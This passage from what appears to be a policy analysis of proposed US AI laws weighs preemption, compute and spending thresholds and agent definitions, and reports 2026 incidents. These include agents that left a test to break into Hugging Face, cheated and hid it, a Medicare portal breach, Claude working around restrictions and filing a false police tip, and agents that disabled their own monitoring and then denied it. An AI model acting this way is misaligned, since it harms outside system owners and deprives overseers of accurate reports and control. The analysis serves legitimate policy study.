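### Retraining and updates

The draft defines an AI model as a set of weights. On a literal reading, a company that changes the weights has made a new model and begun a new period of development. Suppose a state orders a company to fix a chatbot that has been encouraging self-harm, and the company decides that only retraining will work. The state may regulate the chatbot as a product on sale, but on this reading the retraining is development of a new model, which the state may not regulate.

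A sensible court would probably let the state demand a result and let the company choose the method. That is also better policy, since a company can use a filter and retrain the model only where a filter isn't enough. But a state could then demand almost any result, including one that nobody knows how to achieve without redesigning the model.

Updates that do not change a model's weights are easier to classify. Section 121 would treat the tools that OpenAI added to Astra for Dots as deployment, so states could regulate them from the first day. States could also act when OpenAI began routing Dots tasks to other models it had already released. Both updates could affect what happened to a customer's money without changing any weights.

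The same update might also need a new public report under the draft's federal rules on substantial modifications, but only if it called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A feature that lets an agent buy plane tickets could cost customers a lot of money without raising the risk of a catastrophe. State law would then be the only AI-specific law that applied to the feature.

### Open-weight models in other people's hands

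Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a stranger trains the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Section 121 treats the stranger as the developer of the altered model. This is fair to the original company, which may not know that the stranger exists, but it leaves the alteration largely unregulated. States could not regulate the alteration specifically, because it is development. The draft's federal duties apply only to companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue, so they would not apply to the stranger. A state could punish what the stranger later did with the model if it could identify who was responsible.

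A rule on development is most useful before a model's weights are released, since nobody can recall them afterwards. The draft lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a frontier developer might have to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk before releasing them. That assessment ought to cover what the model can do without its safeguards, because people will remove them.

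Rules on use reach further because regulators can find and fine a company that sells an agent built on an altered model. Congress could require the company to cap the agent's spending and keep logs, as it could require OpenAI to. The remaining defences against a criminal running the model at home, such as better security for the systems under attack, are mostly outside AI regulation.

Open weights also complicate ARI's account of which companies can fix which problems. A startup that builds a companion chatbot on an open-weight model has the weights and can retrain them. If it does, it becomes a developer under section 121, and a state rule on how it trains the chatbot would be void. A startup that used the same model unchanged would have no training to protect. The company that did more to shape the chatbot would therefore have more protection from state law, which would be a strange result.

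### A chatbot rule that only retraining can satisfy

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act applies to companies that operate chatbots, so on its face it regulates deployment. Bullock thinks such laws might still be preempted if operators could realistically comply only by changing how they train a model.

The argument comes from *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law barred states from adding rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of some pork and argued that a ban on sales was not a rule for slaughterhouses. The Court disagreed because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", and otherwise a state could impose any rule by banning the sale of meat produced in other ways. If judges read section 121 similarly, they would judge a chatbot law by what it makes companies do rather than by whom it names.

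The outcome would depend partly on the word "specifically". Congress could have displaced every law "relating to" AI development, which would have covered far more, or only laws that "expressly" regulate it, which would have covered less. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. Section 121 also expressly protects laws on the offering and use of AI products, which gives states a better argument than California had in defending its pork law.

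Some duties would be safe on almost any reading. A chatbot operator can verify ages, show a notice every 30 minutes or offer parental controls without changing the model. California's Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed three months after the draft came out, consists largely of duties like these. Laws that prohibit a kind of conversation are the doubtful cases. An operator might comply by using a filter, but the filter may itself be a trained model. A company could then argue that a state demanding a better filter was regulating the development of an AI model. Section 121 covers any model, so a judge would have to explain why the filter was excluded, even though the company's argument sounds absurd.

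Companies would exploit that uncertainty, and a state might drop a good child-safety rule to avoid three years of litigation. Bullock is more concerned about the laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029 than about those they already have.

Regulating only uses would also leave development less free than supporters sometimes suggest, because a strict enough rule on a product forces its developer to change how the model is trained. The real advantage of this approach is that the developer can choose how to comply.

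### What went wrong in 2026

The debate about section 121 began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and the incidents revealed since then help test claims about where the danger arises.

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out an already public attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be working inside a test, but they looked for weaknesses in other organisations' systems and for ways to cheat on the test, and broke into Hugging Face. They also took over public websites to coordinate their work, and planned for some agents to draw attention away from the others, according to a letter in the Office of Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). The test therefore affected Hugging Face and the operators of those websites, none of whom had agreed to take part.

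Senator Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI may have limited an independent audit of the breach, and that the operation seemed broader than the company had acknowledged. OpenAI told other senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Both statements could be true, because a detailed report can omit whatever the outside auditors were not allowed to see. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Hawley opened an investigation on September 10, and that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Seven weeks after the disclosure, senators were still writing to request information that a reporting law could have required within days.

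Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

Anthropic's cases came from evaluations and internal use. On October 9, 2026, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

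Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The model was in use inside Anthropic at the time, but the company had also been selling it since October 2025. Because it was already deployed, Pennsylvania could have regulated that internal work under section 121. If the model had been unreleased, Pennsylvania would have had to rely on general law, even though its police would have received the same false tip.

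On October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent would normally need to be working inside OpenAI to do this. No one outside the company seems to have been harmed, but companies rely on monitoring to notice the other kinds of incident.

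There is less documented harm from released agents. The clearest case is still the one in Australia, where a customer's agent reportedly hacked a fitness class's booking system. Researchers found serious flaws in Perplexity's Comet browser, but those flaws are not evidence that anyone was harmed. The most serious allegations about released products concern chatbots, which families have blamed for several suicides.

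This list shows that each kind of failure is possible, but not that testing is more dangerous than ordinary use. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by October 16, most of them from May or June. That total includes only the cases OpenAI found and chose to publish. A competitor that had published none might have safer agents, or it might have looked less hard. Developers also record what their agents do in tests, while a customer whose agent buys the wrong ticket may just ask for a refund. Counts of published incidents are therefore very weak evidence of how often agents go wrong at any stage.

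### Which rule would have reached each incident

In the table, a release rule means a duty to test or assess a product before the public gets it, and an internal rule means a duty covering tests and the company's own use.

| Incident | Release rule | Internal rule | Law already in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, because the agents were in a test and not in a customer's hands | Yes | Hacking laws forbid the act, but intent is hard to show |
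| Medicare portal | Only if a customer was running the agent | Yes, if OpenAI was running it | Hacking laws, with the same difficulty |
| Claude on real websites | No | Yes | Depends on whether Claude entered a system without permission |
| False police tip | No, because the model was already on sale | Yes | Laws on false reports generally need a person who knew the report was false |
| Weakened monitoring at OpenAI | No | Yes | Probably none, since the monitoring was OpenAI's own |
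| Fitness class booking | Yes, if the tests covered other people's booking systems | No, except through better training | Hacking laws and ordinary claims for damages |
| Suicides that families blame on chatbots | Possibly, if the tests included long conversations | Only through better training | Product liability, which courts have begun to apply |

Rules that apply only at release would not have covered most of the incidents that alarmed Congress. Blumenthal cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason to pass the bill he sponsors with Hawley. But the bill's main prohibition applies only at deployment, so it would not have required OpenAI to contain a test.

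A fairly short internal rule could require companies to keep agents under test off other people's computers unless the owners have agreed, monitor the agents while they work, and report failures quickly. It should also require companies to tell the owner of any system their agents have entered. The June draft would not have required this. Its incident reports would have gone to a federal office and to any state attorneys general who asked for them, but the procedure did not include notifying Canberra. The FRONTIER Act's reports would be faster but confidential. Houchin, who cosponsored the bill, said that an escape like OpenAI's "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", but the first official account of one could still be withheld from the public.

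Keeping tests off the live internet shifts some risk to customers. Anthropic's suspension of such tests removed the danger to real websites, but a model may now be used on a real website for the first time after somebody has bought it. Simulated sites can replace only part of the lost testing, so a rule might let companies test on live sites whose owners have agreed. This would be slower and more expensive but would keep some realism. Without such an exception, a restriction on development can make deployment riskier, and a regulator responsible for only one of them would have little reason to notice.

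Under existing law, a person who did most of what the agents did could go to prison. Blumenthal's letter says the break-ins "could be considered a federal crime". But the main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI appears to have intended only to run a test. The Ninth Circuit concluded in Amazon's case against Perplexity that an agent is only a tool. On that view, OpenAI itself entered Hugging Face's systems, but a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody at OpenAI meant it to happen. Hugging Face could sue for negligence without showing intent, but it would have to prove that OpenAI contained its test carelessly, and no statute defines careful containment. Congress could remove most of that difficulty by making developers liable for the damage whenever their agents enter somebody else's system during a test, whether or not anyone intended it.

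## Whether legal definitions can follow capability

A rule that makes developers pay when their agents enter somebody else's computer doesn't need to define a frontier model. Most of the bills on development need a definition because they would put heavy duties on only a few systems. Their sponsors worry about what a model can do, but that is hard to measure, and a developer may not know it until training is over, so most of the bills rely at least partly on something easier to count.

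| Test | What it measures | How a company could fall outside it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train one model | Use better training methods, or divide the work among several smaller models | FRONTIER Act and Hawley–Blumenthal bill, above 10^26; Sanders–Casar pause, from 10^25 |
| Spending | The cost of one system's compute, or of a company's AI development | Copy methods that others paid to discover, or wait for compute to get cheaper | AI Kill Switch Act, above $100 million per system; upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act |
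| Revenue | The size of the business | Develop a lot and sell little | The same two bills |
| Measured ability | What a system does in tests | Avoid the tests, or do badly in them by accident or design | Sanders–Casar bans on superintelligence and its precursors |

### How quickly a compute threshold ages

The case for counting compute was strongest when better models came mainly from bigger training runs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that larger runs produce more capable models, and that more capable models pose more risk because skills such as automated hacking can be used for harm as well as good. Even then, they wanted regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. The research group Epoch AI also considers training compute a useful proxy for capability. An inspector can check a developer's compute estimate against the number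 of chips and the electricity bill.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 standard tests, into one scale of capability. On that scale, a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

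Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the developer's methods. In the central estimates, *b* rises by 0.297 in a year and *k* is 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability falls that year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The table applies this to a result that first took 10^26 operations. The other two rates come from individual families of Meta's Llama models, which the researchers used to estimate *k*.

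| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 20 times (Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

At the central rate of sixfold improvement a year, a developer could repeat the result after one year with less than a fifth of the compute set by the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Sanders–Casar threshold is ten times lower, so it would last only about 15 months longer. These figures are rough, because the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold and the researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. But even at the fourfold rate, the threshold would become outdated quickly.

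New frontier models have not reliably crossed the line, though leading developers could in principle ensure that they did by using efficiency gains to increase capability. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes later training as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26 operations.

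Anthropic would probably still be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, since one model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. But the Act's safety framework and model reports cover only a company's *frontier models*, those above that threshold. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations might be more capable than a competitor's model trained with 2 × 10^26, yet only the competitor would have to publish a risk assessment at release.

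This suggests lowering the threshold, but other research suggests raising it. As chips improve and budgets grow, more companies can afford a large training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators using a compute threshold will have to raise it over time or cope with many models.

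David Sacks made a similar complaint in October about a bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That gap is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's disclosure, because some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier must have used less than ten times the proposed threshold.

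The two recommendations conflict because they serve different purposes, and no single threshold can serve both. The threshold has to rise as training runs grow if Congress wants to supervise only the few leading companies, but it has to fall if Congress wants to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since that ability remains dangerous even after a better model comes out.

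### Capability that training compute leaves out

A trained model can do more if it has more time, more attempts or better tools. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in 1 of every 20 attempts. If an attacker runs 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This takes 50 times as much computation as one attempt, but the amount used to train the model stays the same. The approach works well for hacking because the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. More than a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, and a training threshold does not depend on how many copies of a model are running.

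Reasoning models also use extra computation, working through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024, through the end of their data, was a reasoning model. They also warn that test scores often depend heavily on the instructions, the surrounding software and the amount of computation at the time of use. A regulator who tests a model without that software and with a short time limit could easily underestimate what a customer with good software can get from it.

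The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. Later training counts towards its threshold, as it does under California's frontier law, SB 53 (definitions on Counsel Stack). A new feature can also require a new report, but only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could add powerful tools to a smaller model without having to report them.

Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. The small model benefits from the computation used to train the large one, but the FRONTIER Act does not expressly count that computation towards the small model's total. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because counting only the final training run would have been misleading.

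Counting computation during use toward the legal total wouldn't work well. A popular chatbot uses an enormous amount to answer questions about recipes and homework, while one dangerous task might need very little. A limit per task would be more sensible, but only the company running the model could check it, and nobody could if the weights were public.

### Spending, revenue and rules for companies

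The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its threshold in dollars instead of operations. It would cover a system if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and does about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations in that time, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the rental price halves, the same money buys about 1.4 × 10^26.

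As compute gets cheaper, the dollar threshold allows more operations, while better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a dangerous capability. If the price of compute halved in the same year that methods came to need one-sixth as many operations, a developer could reproduce a $100 million system for about $8 million, and the copy would not be covered even though the original was.

The bill's revenue test may have a simpler flaw. To be covered, a company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means one particular system, OpenAI would not have been covered for Astra in 2026, because Astra earned nothing in 2025. By January 2027, when coverage could begin, OpenAI would already have replaced Astra with a newer model. Congress should specify that the phrase means all of a company's large systems together, which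 would remove the problem. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties, so a company could keep its most capable model for its own staff and have no duty to build a shutdown switch for it.

Spending tests work better when they apply to a whole company. A developer can stay below a compute threshold by replacing one large model with ten small ones, but this would barely change its total spending. Accountants can also check spending without understanding neural networks. A high minimum largely answers Sacks's worry about startups. The FRONTIER Act's large tier covers only developers that spend an average of at least about $28 million a month on AI development, which few startups could afford.

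However, the Act applies its financial tests only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company could spend $12 billion, keep every model just below that threshold, and have no duties under the Act. Congress could close this gap by covering any company that meets either the compute test or a high spending test. It would also have to extend the duties to models below the compute threshold, or a company covered only because of its spending would have nothing to report.

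Revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford than to how dangerous its work is. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer counts as large only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would be outside the large tier. It would be included if the spending test were the only one.

The main drawback of regulating companies is that no test based on a company's size will catch a small group that copies a large developer's methods, or a criminal who alters an open-weight model. This may be acceptable if new dangers appear first at the largest developers, because supervising them would at least give officials some warning. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California's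 law works for years.

### Whether "superintelligence" is already on sale

The Sanders–Casar ban avoids these stand-ins by referring to ability directly. On September 3, though, the sponsors described that ability in three different ways. The summary from Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quoted a statement from Sanders's office that referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". In a post on X, Sanders described "an artificial mind smarter than any human". A system could easily meet the summary's definition without being smarter than any human.

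OpenAI released Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios. AGI usually means a system with roughly human ability across most mental work. If Astra qualifies, it probably matched people across "a broad range" of tasks, and the sponsors' summary described a product that OpenAI had just put on sale. Brockman's remark isn't strong evidence by itself, because he had a new product to promote and AGI has no settled legal meaning. Executives would presumably stop making such remarks if prosecutors could use them as evidence.

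But the September 3 wording has the same problem, regardless of Brockman. Leading models can write software, translate between dozens of languages, summarise long reports and solve mathematical problems better than the average adult. It would be hard to persuade a court that this range isn't broad. Comparing models with the best specialist in each field would give a different answer, and the sponsors' summary doesn't specify which people to compare them with.

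The introduced bill's wording, under which a system must *exceed* human performance in *most* domains or tasks, is stricter but has the same gap. If a regulator tested a system on 100 tasks, the system might beat the average adult at 80 of them, the typical professional at 45 and the world's best specialist at 10. It would be a superintelligence by the first comparison but not by the other two. If the regulator then added 100 tasks that require hands or long personal acquaintance, and the system failed them all, it would beat the average adult at only 40% of the list and become legal again. Congress would have to specify both the people and the tasks, or leave much of that decision to the new department.

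The phrase "can easily be modified" in the September 3 summary fixes one weakness of compute thresholds, because it covers a model that becomes much more capable with better tools. But it also makes an already broad definition broader. A modification that is easy for a team of engineers at OpenAI may be impossible for a customer, and a developer would have to guess what modifications others might discover.

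The ability to deceive humans, one of the bill's precursors, does not distinguish future systems from present ones. During the exercise that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Even a model that never did this would have the ability in some sense, since any model that can write a convincing villain can also lie convincingly. A ban on the ability could cover almost every capable chatbot.

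Two other bills treat deception more sensibly, as an event that a company must report. The FRONTIER Act requires a report only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system that conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, but excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". OpenAI might argue that this excludes the Hugging Face breach, which the company disclosed two days before the bill's introduction. The better reading is that the agents had left the test by the time they broke into another company, but the bill should state explicitly that the exclusion ends when a system leaves the test.

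Congress could write a narrower ban on a specific ability, such as breaking into well-defended systems without human help. Experts could test for that much more consistently than for "human performance". But before OpenAI released Astra, it decided that the model might have this ability, so even a precise definition could cover products on sale. Congress would then have to decide whether to withdraw them, allow them with safeguards, or set the line higher.

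### Revising thresholds and repeating tests

Letting officials change a legal threshold is the obvious way to fix it when it becomes outdated. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, yet those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold.

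Reviews would have to take place at least every two years, and changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 36 in two years. An official who noticed this could only ask Congress for an amendment. The power to raise thresholds could still help spare small companies, but in the lowest tier they would only have to report on their models and serious incidents. Leaving out a dangerous model seems a worse mistake than asking a harmless company for a few extra reports.

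The AI Kill Switch Act is more flexible because it would require the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward, considering capabilities and the burden on small businesses. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft of the Great American AI Act provided for annual recommendations rather than updates, starting in 2028. The power to broaden or narrow the definitions gives companies less certainty and officials more room for favouritism. Congress could limit those problems by requiring published evidence and a comment period for each change.

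A second remedy is to use compute or spending only to decide which developers must submit to regular tests, and to base the heavier duties on the results. This is probably better than relying on any one number, but it requires reliable tests. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Ho and colleagues note that models often outgrow a benchmark within months or years. On simulated data, their method for detecting sudden accelerations in progress raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of cases with no acceleration. That rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to a closer look, but not if it automatically stops a company from working.

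Developers have suggested other measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a certain milestone. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could be very different as agents. Officials might still use loss as an early warning before a company turns a model into an agent.

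Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These measures address Casar's worry about recursive self-improvement more directly than any compute figure. But companies could easily calculate them differently. For example, if an AI system runs an experiment that a person designed, someone has to decide how much of the research the AI did. A law using these measures would need common accounting rules and auditors to check that companies follow them.

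### What counts as an agent

Rules on deployment also depend on terms that are hard to define. The contract laws from around 2000 define an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, which describes much ordinary automation. The AI Kill Switch Act refers to software that "operates autonomously" by using AI. Its $100 million threshold excludes small programs, but a consumer law couldn't use that threshold, because an agent built on a cheap model can still empty a bank account.

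The table applies both tests to some familiar products. The last column applies a possible definition based on access, which depends on whether a model chooses actions that spend money, send messages, delete files or share data.

| Product | Acts without review of each step | "Operates autonomously" using AI | Model chooses actions with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monthly bill payment | Yes | No, if it uses no AI | No, because the customer chose the payee |
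| Spam filter | Yes | Probably | Only if it deletes mail |
| Personal agent that asks before every purchase | Arguably not | Arguably not | Yes |
| Email program with a built-in AI that drafts replies and sends them after one click | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Shop's chatbot that issues refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the first two tests, if "autonomous" means that nobody approves the action, a company could add a confirmation button and argue that its product is no longer an agent. These tests could also miss an AI feature inside an email program while covering a separate product that does the same thing. The AI Kill Switch Act at least covers companies that operate systems incorporating a large model, if they meet its revenue test, so such a company could not avoid the Act just by building its agent into other software.

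Congress could avoid much of this by attaching duties to each kind of access a model is given. Software that lets a model spend money would need an enforceable spending cap, and software that lets it send messages would need to keep a record of them. A spam filter that only moved mail to another folder would carry almost no duties. When a company gave an existing agent a new permission, the matching duty would apply immediately, regardless of which model the agent used or how little compute had gone into it.

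The law would have to define access by what an agent can reach, since its official permissions may be misleading. An agent permitted only to read emails can still leak them if it can also open a web address, because an attacker may be able to make it put private text in the address. A rule for developers could similarly require stronger containment for any agent that can run code and reach the live internet, whether or not the model behind it counts as frontier.

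This approach does little about dangerous advice. A model that helps someone design a biological weapon needs no access beyond a chat window, so Congress would still have to define which models can give that help.

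## How fast Congress and regulators move compared with products

Even good definitions won't help much if Congress adopts them after the products have changed again. The British scholar David Collingridge described a version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the law professor Gary Marchant described what he called the "pacing problem", arguing that technology was speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down.

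Collingridge's dilemma would remain even if Congress could pass a law overnight, because Congress would still have to choose between acting before it knows a technology's effects and acting late. Sanders and Casar would rather act before the effects are known, while people who want to regulate only uses would rather wait. Marchant's problem is more practical, and a faster legislature or a differently written law could reduce it.

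Some lawyers reply that the law often doesn't need to keep up. In 1996 the judge Frank Easterbrook argued for applying general rules to cyberspace instead of inventing a special law for it. Negligence law and the FTC's ban on deceptive practices already apply to personal agents, although both predate them. This is a good answer for ordinary harms. But under a general standard, a company mostly learns afterwards what it did wrong, and such a standard can't create a reporting system, license an auditor or give an official the power to stop a model.

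### Six months of releases and bills

The table sets product releases and incidents beside what lawmakers and regulators did at about the same time.

| 2026 | Products and incidents | Lawmakers and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| June | Researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 | Obernolte and Trahan published their draft. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, then lifted the restrictions. The House passed the KIDS Act |
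| July | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach (July 21) | Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act (July 23) |
| September 3–9 | OpenAI released Astra, and Meta launched Muse | Sanders and Casar announced their ban. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| September 16–18 | No major release | A senator blocked one AI safety bill. Eleven AI bills were out of committee with no House vote. The House went home |
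| September 29 | OpenAI released Dots | A senator blocked another safety bill. Six companies signed the White House accord |
| October | Muse passed 10 million accounts, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra | Congress was away for the election campaign |
| November | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Democrats won both chambers. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on AI chips |
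| December 2 | OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan and to Europe | The EU's ban on "nudification" apps began to apply |

From September to November, OpenAI released four models and a personal agent, and Congress enacted no law on frontier models or agents.

Members of Congress drafted AI bills quickly. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might not cover the breach that prompted it, possibly because it was written so fast. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

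Committees can also work fairly quickly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, though none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in Broadband Breakfast's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills together, including one on federal data and one on AI security, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would take them up before this Congress ended.

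In September 2024, the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills (CRA, *House Science Committee Passes Nine Bills*, 2024), all by voice vote. DLA Piper (2024) warned that Congress might run out of time to pass them, even though they were not controversial. One of them, the CREATE AI Act, would have given researchers shared computing resources, but it expired when that Congress ended.

The slow part is usually getting a vote in the full chamber, which the majority's leaders control. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026). Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". The House then left early and did not plan to return until after the midterms, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). Hawley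 and Blumenthal were asking for a vote on their testing bill at the time. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that recent incidents and warnings from AI companies' employees had made members of the two parties more willing to work together. That helped produce bills, but Johnson still decided what the House voted on.

### The two bills that Republican senators blocked

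A senator who doesn't want to wait for a committee can ask the Senate to pass a bill by *unanimous consent*. This takes minutes, but it fails if a single senator objects. Sponsors of two AI safety bills tried it in September.

On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to include a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing such a broad requirement. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence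 instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

Both senators had a point. Kennedy seems to have asked the Senate to pass the bill on the day it first saw the text, since Stanciuc (2026) had reported only the day before, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that he was about to introduce it. No committee had checked which products the bill would cover. But Paul's example supports a narrower definition, which a committee could write in a few weeks without a separate study of superintelligence.

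In the other attempt, on September 29, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Warner's office said that Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Cruz's reason is less clear, but he was negotiating a different AI bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and may not have wanted another one to pass first. Those talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

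Senate Democrats also blocked a House-passed bill on the electricity costs of data centres because they thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called the bill "relatively toothless" and the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election. Senators can therefore block a bill because they find it too strong or too weak, and a compromise on frontier models would probably attract both complaints.

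### Laws that passed, and duties that slipped

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress can legislate on AI. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not, so the bill expired and its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it again in February, the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May.

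The European Union offers two more cases in its ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people and its duties for high-risk systems. Both went through the same amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Measure | First proposed | Became law | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | June 2024 | May 19, 2025 | At once for the crime of publishing images; May 19, 2026 for platforms |
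| EU nudification ban | During negotiations on a bill from November 2025 | July 27, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
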